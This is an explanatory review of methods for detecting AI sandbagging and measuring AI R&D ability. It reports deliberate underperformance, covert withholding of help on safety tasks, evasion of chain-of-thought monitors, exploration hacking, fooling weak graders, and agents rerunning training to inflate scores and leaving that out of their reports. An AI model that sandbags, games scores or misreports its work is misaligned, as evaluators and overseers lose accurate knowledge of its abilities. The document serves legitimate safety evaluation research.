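
Here *ν* is the expected reward from the remaining tests, *P*<sub>surv</sub> is the probability of staying below the threshold, and *μ* is the average reward per step from the agent's favourite action. When *T*′ is large, the second term outweighs the first, and the agent does best by holding back during the tests.

The evaluator then calculates how likely the observed scores would be from an agent that sandbags optimally and from an incompetent agent that always takes the weakest action. If the scores are sufficiently more likely from the incompetent agent, the evaluator rejects the sandbagging explanation.

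Suppose, for illustration, that an incompetent agent scores zero on 90% of tests and a sandbagging agent scores zero on 70%. Ten zeros in a row are then about 12 times as likely from the incompetent agent, because (0.9/0.7)¹⁰ is about 12.3. If the sandbagging agent instead scores zero on 88% of tests, ten zeros in a row are only about 1.25 times as likely from the incompetent agent, so this result barely helps distinguish the two.

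Dyer and colleagues found this problem in simulations that used 50 tests with scores from 0 to 90. With a threshold of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100, it was almost useless once the agent expected 100 unsupervised steps, because an able agent had to behave much like an incompetent one to survive. They recommend keeping the agent unaware of how strict the threshold is and how long it might later act unsupervised.

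The method's assumptions are demanding. The agent must know the rules and the threshold, and follow the optimal strategy for them. The evaluator must know how likely each score is for each action the agent could take, and how an incompetent agent would behave. A real model that lacks a skill often succeeds at some tasks and makes serious attempts at others, rather than always choosing the weakest action. In most AI R&D evaluations, each run also starts afresh, so the model can't keep track of its total score. Cacioli notes that the method has only been tested in simulations, so for now it is better suited to thinking about how thresholds affect behaviour than to judging a real model's scores.

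### The chain of thought as evidence of intent

Scores alone rarely show why a model did badly, but its written reasoning sometimes does. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that it was unlikely to be sandbagging, or strategically underperforming (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating, which showed that GPT-5 sometimes wrote down reasoning it might have had cause to hide, and that the reviewer could spot it. This makes the review's failure to find sandbagging more informative.

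METR also asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the scores and monitoring results were not misleading. A developer knows things about a model's training that an outsider can't find in transcripts, but this part of the argument depends on the developer being honest and well informed.

In a related experiment, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice this. That is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, but less so for sandbagging, because a decision to make less effort may need very little reasoning. Astra's covert underperformance on safety tasks is consistent with this concern, since most of the gap remained after OpenAI removed every run with a stated decision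 to withhold help.

A monitor that flagged any ethical doubt would catch more cases, but people would have to work out which of them mattered. Astra expressed such doubt in 7.9% of safety-related requests, about 30 times the share in which it stated that it had decided to withhold help silently.

GPT-6 Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI measured this by asking models to change their reasoning in particular ways. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When told that someone was monitoring its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it.

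The more likely a review is to catch sandbagging, the more a clean result should reassure the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging, and the reviewer never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the review would catch sandbagging 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if it would catch it 10% of the time.

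Reading more transcripts helps if the reviewer's misses are independent. According to Cacioli, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could sandbag undetected by a chain-of-thought monitor 16% to 36% of the time. Even at the higher rate, a monitor would miss five independent cases in a row only 0.6% of the time. But if a model consistently leaves its intention out of its reasoning, the misses are not independent, and an evaluator may learn little more from a thousand transcripts than from one.

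There are still reasons to give the chain of thought some weight. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary text. It therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's broader alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, although the company acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what those tests can show.

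METR's argument about GPT-5 was reasonable for that model, but a clean review would not be enough to support the same argument about GPT-6 Astra. A written decision to underperform would still be strong evidence of sandbagging. An evaluator can test how much the absence of such a decision means for a particular model by telling the model to sandbag on some tasks and measuring how often the reviewer notices. OpenAI's tests of this kind suggest that, for Astra, the absence is very weak evidence against sandbagging.

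## Probing and retraining a model to reveal hidden capability

If a model doesn't reveal in its answers or written reasoning that it is underperforming on purpose, an evaluator who sees only those may never find out. With access to the model's weights, the evaluator can look for signs of deception in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The evaluator can also add random noise to the weights to see whether the score rises, or train the model on correct solutions until it stops underperforming. To test these methods, researchers need models that they know can do better than their scores suggest.

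### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained password-locked models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure each model's score with the password.

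The researchers trained models to hide their ability in programming, maths, finding faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns very little from a one-letter answer. Examples written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used.

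These models are reasonable stand-ins for a model that underperforms in some situations and would do better with a different prompt. But the lock is a simple rule, while a real model's reasons for sandbagging might depend on the situation in complicated ways. The hidden skill may also be unusually easy to bring out, because the researchers had just trained the model to use it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models with the lock from the start, to test whether adding it late made it easy to remove. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many.

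A model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might also resist retraining, which a password-locked model has no reason to do. But it may have to reason about when and how to underperform, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. A method that can't unlock a password-locked model is therefore a poor choice for finding real sandbagging, but a method that can unlock one may still fail to find it.

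### How probes, noise and training work

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and records the activations at one layer of the network. Each example gives a list of numbers, *a*. The probe learns a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot a + b$$

A high probe score means that the activations resemble those from the dishonest examples. The researcher can score every token of a test transcript and average the scores. The labelled examples are usually much simpler than the test, so the probe may react to something other than dishonesty, such as negative wording. The researcher also needs scores from ordinary conversations to decide what counts as high. If the model is already deceptive in those conversations, its score on the test will look normal.

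Noise works differently. Random changes to the weights normally damage a network, so an honest model's score should fall. If the mechanism behind the sandbagging is more fragile than the skill it hides, moderate noise may disrupt the sandbagging first, and the score will rise before it falls. Researchers measure this with an improvement ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

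Using the highest accuracy across noise levels biases the result upwards, just as picking the best of several scaffolds does. Suppose an honest model has a true accuracy of 40%, noise has no effect on it, and an evaluator tests it at ten noise levels with 100 questions each. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten results will average about 47.5%, or 1.19 times the true accuracy, even though the model isn't sandbagging. Using the same questions each time reduces this effect, but the evaluator still needs an honest model for comparison.

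Ordinary fine-tuning, which evaluators also use for elicitation, trains the model on correct solutions and makes it more likely to write similar answers. The model cannot avoid the right answer during this training because the evaluator supplies it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. This requires only a grader, but the model has to succeed at least occasionally.

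### The UK auditing game

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which AISI wrote with researchers from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. It describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, hacking, science questions and tic-tac-toe.

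Two of the models were password-locked, and the other three were honest. The red team trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, and gave some models harmless quirks that were likely to cause false alarms. The blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest, for comparison.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each honest model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

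| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It probably exaggerated its probabilities to improve its chances of winning, but that doesn't explain why it recommended deploying Cedar.

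Reading transcripts produced both misses and false alarms. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, while an automated reviewer thought Baobab's 49.9% on the science test was suspiciously close to half. The team also found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better, but Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. An evaluator who expects a new frontier model to beat its predecessor could make the same mistake.

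The team had done much better in an earlier practice game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest ones. Its success at catching crude sandbagging therefore poorly predicted how it would do against careful sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

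| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Raised honest models' scores too |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in case it revealed its training | Did not separate sandbagging models from honest ones |
| Probes for deception | Right about Cedar, but failed on Oak and raised false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as the deception probes |
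| Adding noise to the weights* | Small improvements, often in honest behaviour as well |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into patterns that people can try to interpret* | Found some suspicious patterns, but might also have raised false alarms |
| Training on an example from the same test | Recovered full performance, but some honest models improved too |
| Training on an example from a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
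| Training the model not to refuse harmful requests | Produced no improvement |

The deception probes were arguably the best method of the first phase. Cedar's probe scores were high on many of the tests, and later analysis confirmed that they fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, which set off the probes whether or not the model was sandbagging. Maple's probe scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. This false alarm disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

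The blue team tested the probes by telling the models to sandbag and checking whether probe scores rose as performance fell. Oak's scores didn't rise, which showed that its probe didn't work at all, so the team ignored it. Evaluators should run this simple check before treating a low probe score as reassuring.

Noise gave a weak signal. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it wasn't. At those ratios, a model that scores 40% would rise to 43.8% if it was sandbagging and 41.5% if it wasn't. Noise had typically doubled performance in models that were merely instructed to sandbag, so results from instructed models can make the method look much better than it is.

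### Why training removes sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team trained the suspect model many times on one transcript of a stronger model solving a question from the test, and kept the version with the highest score. Cedar then scored even higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking test, but the researchers did so afterwards and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

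Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain can't have come from removing the sandbagging. Honest models improved too, with Baobab gaining ten points on the science test and the trusted Llama model gaining ten on part of the reasoning test. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached almost 100% because the opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

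A higher score after training does little to prove that a model was sandbagging. Suppose that 10% of models sandbag, and that training raises the scores of all sandbagging models and 30% of honest models by at least ten points. A model that gains at least ten points has only about a 27% chance of having been sandbagging. A model that gains less can't have been sandbagging, but only because this example assumes that training always works on sandbagging models.

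An evaluator estimating capability often doesn't need to know why the score rose. If new questions confirm the higher score, it is the better estimate of what the model can do with modest training. The cause still matters because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, which a company could overlook if it simply trained the sandbagging away.

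Training can also help test whether a model is inclined to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a note to each of a series of data-analysis questions. The note says that the question is part of a dangerous-capability test and that a model able to answer it could also falsify research results. A model that doesn't believe the note has no reason to underperform, so the researchers train it on invented documents that support the note's claim. If the score then falls, the model may be willing to sandbag when it thinks a test is real, though this wouldn't show that it had sandbagged on any other test.

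### When a model avoids what training would reward

Correct examples are not always available, and evaluators may then have to rely on reinforcement learning. A model could defeat this by exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding the actions that training would reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied this with a common method in which the model makes several attempts at each task. The training compares each attempt's reward, *R*<sub>i</sub>, with the group's average:

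$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive *A*<sub>i</sub> more likely and those with a negative *A*<sub>i</sub> less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same, so the method sets every *A*<sub>i</sub> to zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

If each group has eight attempts, a weak model that tries its best and succeeds 5% of the time will have at least one success in about 34% of groups. A capable model that deliberately holds its success rate to 0.1% will have at least one in only 0.8% of groups. Training therefore has far fewer successes to reinforce in the capable model than in the weak one.

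Jang and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform on coding tasks related to AI R&D. One model normally passed about 65% of test cases, but only about 20% when the code contained a cue that suggested a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost performance in a weakly trained version but had little effect on a strongly trained one. Training both versions on good solutions from a smaller model fully restored the suppressed ability within about 100 steps. Adding moderate noise to the weights also raised scores when the cue was present and lowered them when it was absent, a clearer result than in the auditing game.

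Grading that gives partial credit makes exploration hacking harder. If each problem has several test cases, different attempts will pass different numbers of them, and training can reinforce the better ones. This is encouraging for AI R&D tasks with continuous scores, such as making a program faster. However, Greenblatt and colleagues found that continuous rewards somewhat sped up the recovery of locked abilities but did not change the overall results much.

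There is less evidence that frontier models engage in exploration hacking by choice. Jang and colleagues gave 12 of them a virology test and left files about their training for them to find. An AI judge classed 23.3% of attempts as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information, and 17.9% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that models don't exploration-hack spontaneously, since many reasoned about the training without underperforming. But 17.9% is not negligible, and it came from a setting where the models had to look for the information. Exploration hacking was rare in a different version of the experiment, where the prompt told models only that they were in training.

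### Training with a supervisor weaker than the model

As models improve, they may become more capable than the people and models checking their work. Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can still remove sandbagging in that case. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, their red team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers when its system prompt told it to. The model did so up to 90% of the time.

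The blue team had to recover the model's ability on Olympiad maths, science questions and programming problems. It could use GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B as a supervisor, and it had ten verified answers. The red team knew the blue team's training methods and could prepare for them.

| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
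| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B, on maths | 40% |
| Imitating the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, on maths | None in nearly all runs |
| Imitating a weak supervisor, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

When the blue team used only reinforcement learning with a weak supervisor, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor found convincing, so its rewards rose but its accuracy didn't. Rewarding it only for the ten verified questions avoided this problem but led to exploration hacking, in which the model never tried the correct answers. Training the model to imitate the supervisor got it to make genuine attempts, even if the supervisor was often wrong, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the attempts that worked. The combination succeeded even with Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor.

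The results were much worse when the model could tell whether it was in training or in use. With the weakest supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on maths and from 99% to 60% on science. At 36% recovery, a model whose true score on a maths test was 50% would score about 18%. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the gains from imitation. A model that can tell the difference can answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then go back to sandbagging. The evaluator therefore needs to keep the system prompt, formatting and surrounding information the same during training and testing. This is difficult with frontier models that are good at recognising tests.

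The model in Ryd and colleagues' experiment was sandbagging because it had been instructed to, so the training may have worked only by weakening its instruction-following. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* found this effect in a related experiment, where training recovered hidden ability by making a model worse at following its system prompt in general. If the same thing happened here, the method would be less effective against a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

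### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues took a new approach by studying how attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, work together. They recorded the output of every head in four open models on 400 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered the questions twice, once with instructions to be correct and once with instructions and incentives to be wrong.

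The researchers linked the quarter of head pairs whose outputs varied most closely together, then used four methods to sort the heads into groups with many internal links. In all 16 combinations of model and method, the groups had fewer internal links when the model was sandbagging. The drop was small, at 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of all possible links, but rewording the honest instructions never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

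They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links within their groups. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Training a small adjustment to each of these heads on correct examples recovered even more. The table gives average accuracy on a general-knowledge test for a sandbagging 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

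| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Adding noise to all weights | 33% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 68% |
| Training only the selected heads | 71% |

The new method's three-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is well within the variation between runs, although its results were much more consistent. On one password-locked model, the new method reached 52% accuracy, compared with 28% for fine-tuning the whole model. But putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58%, so an evaluator should try that before the more complicated methods.

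Niyigaba and colleagues don't claim that the change in links causes sandbagging. Their method also depends on comparing honest answers with sandbagged ones. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging by its own choice can tell it to answer honestly, but can't be sure that it will. If the model sandbags even when told to answer honestly, the comparison may pick out the wrong heads.

### What carries over to AI R&D tasks

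Most of these experiments used short questions with clear answers, and training on correct solutions was the most reliable method. Correct solutions to AI R&D tasks are harder to obtain. METR has a person complete each of its tasks at least once, but the finished code doesn't show the decisions that led to it. Taylor and colleagues warn that imitating another model's demonstrations can disrupt how a reasoning model thinks, which could itself lower the model's score.

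A demonstration can also reveal the answer. The auditing game's science test contained many questions of the same type, so training on one left others for measuring the result. RE-Bench's seven problems differ greatly, however, and training on a solution to the one with scrambled embeddings would reveal the fault, as a hint in the prompt would. Training on the other six problems avoids this, but might not work on a model that sandbags selectively, as Oak did.

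One possible solution is to use successful runs from an older model that the evaluator has more reason to trust. Jang and colleagues' results with a smaller model's solutions support this, although they selected those solutions for quality and left training on easier tasks to future work. Such runs should be plentiful for RE-Bench, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its attempts. But none exist for tasks that no earlier model could do, which are the tasks where hidden ability would matter most.

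Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it does need a huge number of attempts. One of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods used 32,000 attempts on short problems. METR's guidelines imply a cost of $800 per attempt for an eight-hour task, so 32,000 attempts would cost about $26 million. Open-ended research also lacks a reliable grader, and Ryd and colleagues' results show that a model may learn to fool a weak grader.

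Adding noise to a model takes less compute than retraining it, but still a lot. Jang and colleagues tested 31 noise levels with three random seeds each. Doing the same with an AI R&D suite would mean running it about 90 times. Noise is also more likely to cause a fatal error in a long task, so damage to the model could hide any improvement from disrupting the sandbagging.

Probes need no extra runs, but long transcripts make their scores harder to interpret. METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 up to eight million tokens per run in one experiment. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 10,000, a run of that length will produce about 800 false alarms. Averaging the score over the whole run could miss a real decision to underperform, since a decision that takes up 50 tokens would barely change the average. The decision might also lead to a small act of sabotage, such as reading the wrong data file,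 that looks just like an honest mistake.

Outside evaluators often can't use any of these methods, because companies rarely give them the weights or let them train the model. A company could train the model itself on demonstrations the evaluator chooses, then let the evaluator test the trained model on tasks the company hasn't seen. It could also try the same training on a password-locked copy of the model, as METR suggests for elicitation in general. If the training doesn't unlock that copy, the evaluator learns very little from its failure to raise the original model's score.

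## Finding which part of research the model fails at

A low score that remains after the earlier checks probably reflects a real limit on the model. But research takes several skills, and the score doesn't show which ones the model lacks. If it lacks only good ideas, a laboratory's researchers can supply those and leave the rest to the model. If it can't tell whether a bad result comes from a flawed experiment or a flawed idea, someone has to supervise it throughout.

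An evaluator can narrow down where the model fails by doing one part of the work for it and rerunning the task. If the score rises a lot, the model was weak at that part. If the score barely moves, something else is limiting it.

### What supplying an idea can show

Suppose a project succeeds only if the model finds a good idea, with probability *a*, and then makes it work, with probability *b*. The success rate is

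$$p = ab$$

When the evaluator supplies a good idea, the model's success rate is *b*. Dividing its unaided success rate by *b* gives *a*. In these invented results, the unaided success rate is 4%.

| Success with the idea supplied | Implied chance of finding a good idea | Implied chance of making it work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |

The three models score the same on the original task, but only the one in the last row would be productive if people gave it ideas.

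This calculation assumes that the supplied idea is as easy to carry out as the ones the model would have found, which may be wrong. An evaluator who supplies the idea by giving the model a research paper may also unintentionally help with the execution, because the paper contains settings, experiments and expected results.

If the model is weak in several areas, supplying one part may have no visible effect. Suppose a project has three parts and the model gets each of them right 10% of the time. It will succeed in one project out of 1,000 on its own, one out of 100 with one part supplied, and one out of ten with two. An evaluator who runs each condition five times will probably see only failures in the first two. An evaluator can often learn more by starting with enough help for the model to succeed, and then taking away one part at a time.

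Scores obtained with this help don't show what the model can do alone, so evaluators should report them separately.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can discover a machine learning technique as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. SDPO is a form of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

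Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run 100 AI training chips for 30 hours. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and a sandbox kept them off the internet. Each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong baseline. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and try again until they succeeded or gave up.

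Owen and Bye report the results as a share of SDPO's gain over the baseline. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a technique that scored 53.5 would get 35% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique got 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the technique, the share fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods, so it is little evidence that Sol can invent new ones. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

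Both models reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless technique look better. Suppose such a technique's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and SDPO gains five points. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like 30% of SDPO's gain.

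In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained network). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much of it was intentional.

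The models' reasoning therefore makes it unlikely that they failed because they didn't understand noise. It also makes sandbagging unlikely, since a model that wanted to look weak would have no reason to inflate its score.

### When the model already knew the answer

While Epoch was working on the evaluation, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch tested two of them and reran Fable 5 with the text of the paper.

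| Model | Knowledge of the SDPO paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
| Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised in part | Best score of any model, but below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised in part | Below SDPO |
| Fable 5 | Given the text | Below SDPO |

The models that knew the idea still fell clearly short of the original result, which they should have roughly matched if they had lacked only the idea. Owen and Bye therefore conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck too. In the first two rows, neither model produced a useful new technique, which suggests that finding ideas is still a problem.

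The two Fable 5 results give the clearest comparison, because only the model's access to the paper changed. GPT-6 Astra's higher score is harder to interpret. Astra is newer than Sol, so better general skills may explain some of the difference, although Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memorisation. Astra built its technique on a partial reimplementation of SDPO and searched the starting code for that name, but it didn't mention SDPO when it presented the result.

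Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Since SDPO had worked for its inventors, the more likely explanations were a bug, a poor choice of settings or too small an experiment. "Execution" therefore includes both writing code and deciding whether a bad result is due to the idea or to a mistake in testing it.

Running the task again with working SDPO code would help separate skill at implementation from skill at interpreting experiments. If the model then matched the paper, it had probably struggled to implement the method. If it still dropped the method after a few noisy results, it was probably bad at interpreting experiments.

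The scores may also be low because the instructions asked for a novel technique, which might have discouraged models from copying one they knew. Better elicitation might have raised the scores too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D. If those limits applied in Epoch's runs, Fable 5's lack of progress may partly reflect a safeguard.

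The human standard is also demanding, because SDPO is one published success and many other human attempts to improve post-training presumably failed. To compare models with typical researchers, Epoch would need to know how often a human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would find something as good as SDPO.

### Two shadow evaluations

A program can measure whether a post-training technique works, but many research questions have no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such questions in what they call shadow evaluations. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Because the findings aren't public, the agent can't look them up or remember them from training.

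The researchers took both questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first, which they call Personas, was how the characters a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The second, TabPFN, was how to detect when the nature of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed.

Each agent consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 and a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had GPU credits, access to the open web, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six.

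The reviewers rejected both papers, giving Personas two points out of six and TabPFN one. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no internal signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

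The agents did not fail at engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome themselves was a fault in the scaffold. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers noted that these ideas resembled the authors' early approaches. The agents struggled after that, even though the researchers had supplied much of what an agent might have lacked.

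| What the researchers supplied | What happened |
|---|---|
| A rule to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient | The Personas agent settled on a method after five hours |
| Reviews from AI tools | The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but kept the same approach |
| Separate agents that could start without knowledge of earlier failures | The agents rarely used them to start again |
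| An extra day | Both final papers were still below the agents' own standard for acceptance |

This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the researchers supplied all of this help in both runs. But it does make some explanations less likely, such as a lack of criticism. The agents had plenty of it, and their own final reviews raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made.

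### What the logs showed

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the study's leaders. They found that both agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, quickly rejected them based on small or artificial datasets, and moved to a less interesting idea after each rejection. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left.

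Both agents often changed details, rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither abandoned its project and started again. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have contributed to this. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards writing up a negative result.

The agents also spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) found similar impatience and poor resource management in older models, including GPT-5.

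To address the unspent money, Kirgis and colleagues did one further run on the TabPFN question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, and a fresh review of its paper. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a dataset with real changes in the data, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial changes, but its experiments were still too small and it made no novel contribution.

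This run shows that an agent can use its whole budget and still fail in much the same way, so planning how to spend the budget may matter more than spending all of it. It doesn't show what the restart loop achieved by itself, because the model and scaffold changed at the same time.

Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and a check of the code and logs found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The difference may come from the tasks, since rerunning an experiment until the number improves is more useful for beating a baseline than for writing a paper that an expert will review.

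### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two failures are a very small sample. Based on the pass/fail results alone, the success rate could be as high as 78%, by the bound given earlier. The reviewers' comments narrow this range somewhat, because neither paper was close to acceptance. But both questions called for original empirical work at the level of a top conference, and the agents might have done better at making small improvements to an existing method.

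The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have marked down approaches that differed from theirs. The agents' own AI reviews provide a partial check on this bias, since those reviewers had no competing paper to defend and still found many of the same faults. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

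Blind review would remove some of this bias but add noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Another option would be to have researchers outside the original team write a paper on the same question, then give reviewers that paper and the model's without saying which is which. The reviewers would still prefer their own approach, but that preference would affect both papers.

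Poor elicitation is probably the most serious objection. The fault in OpenClaw forced the scaffold to reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of what it had learned each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor despite the difference in resets. A comparison of two runs on different questions can't settle this, but the run in Codex avoided the fault and still had many of the same problems.

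More reasoning clearly helped. In pilot runs with no reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. The main runs used the second-highest reasoning setting because agents often timed out at the highest one, so the scores may understate what the model can do. After the pilots, the researchers also asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. It changed many rules based on a single run, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems.

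Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, and they say this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs. They released the reviews and logs so others can check, except for the logs of the project whose paper was still private.

Engineering and cheating are largely ruled out, so the most likely remaining explanations are poor scientific judgement, trouble keeping track of instructions and time over several days, and limits in the scaffold. The co-authors disagree about what was wrong with the agents' judgement. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they stuck too rigidly to their early conclusions.

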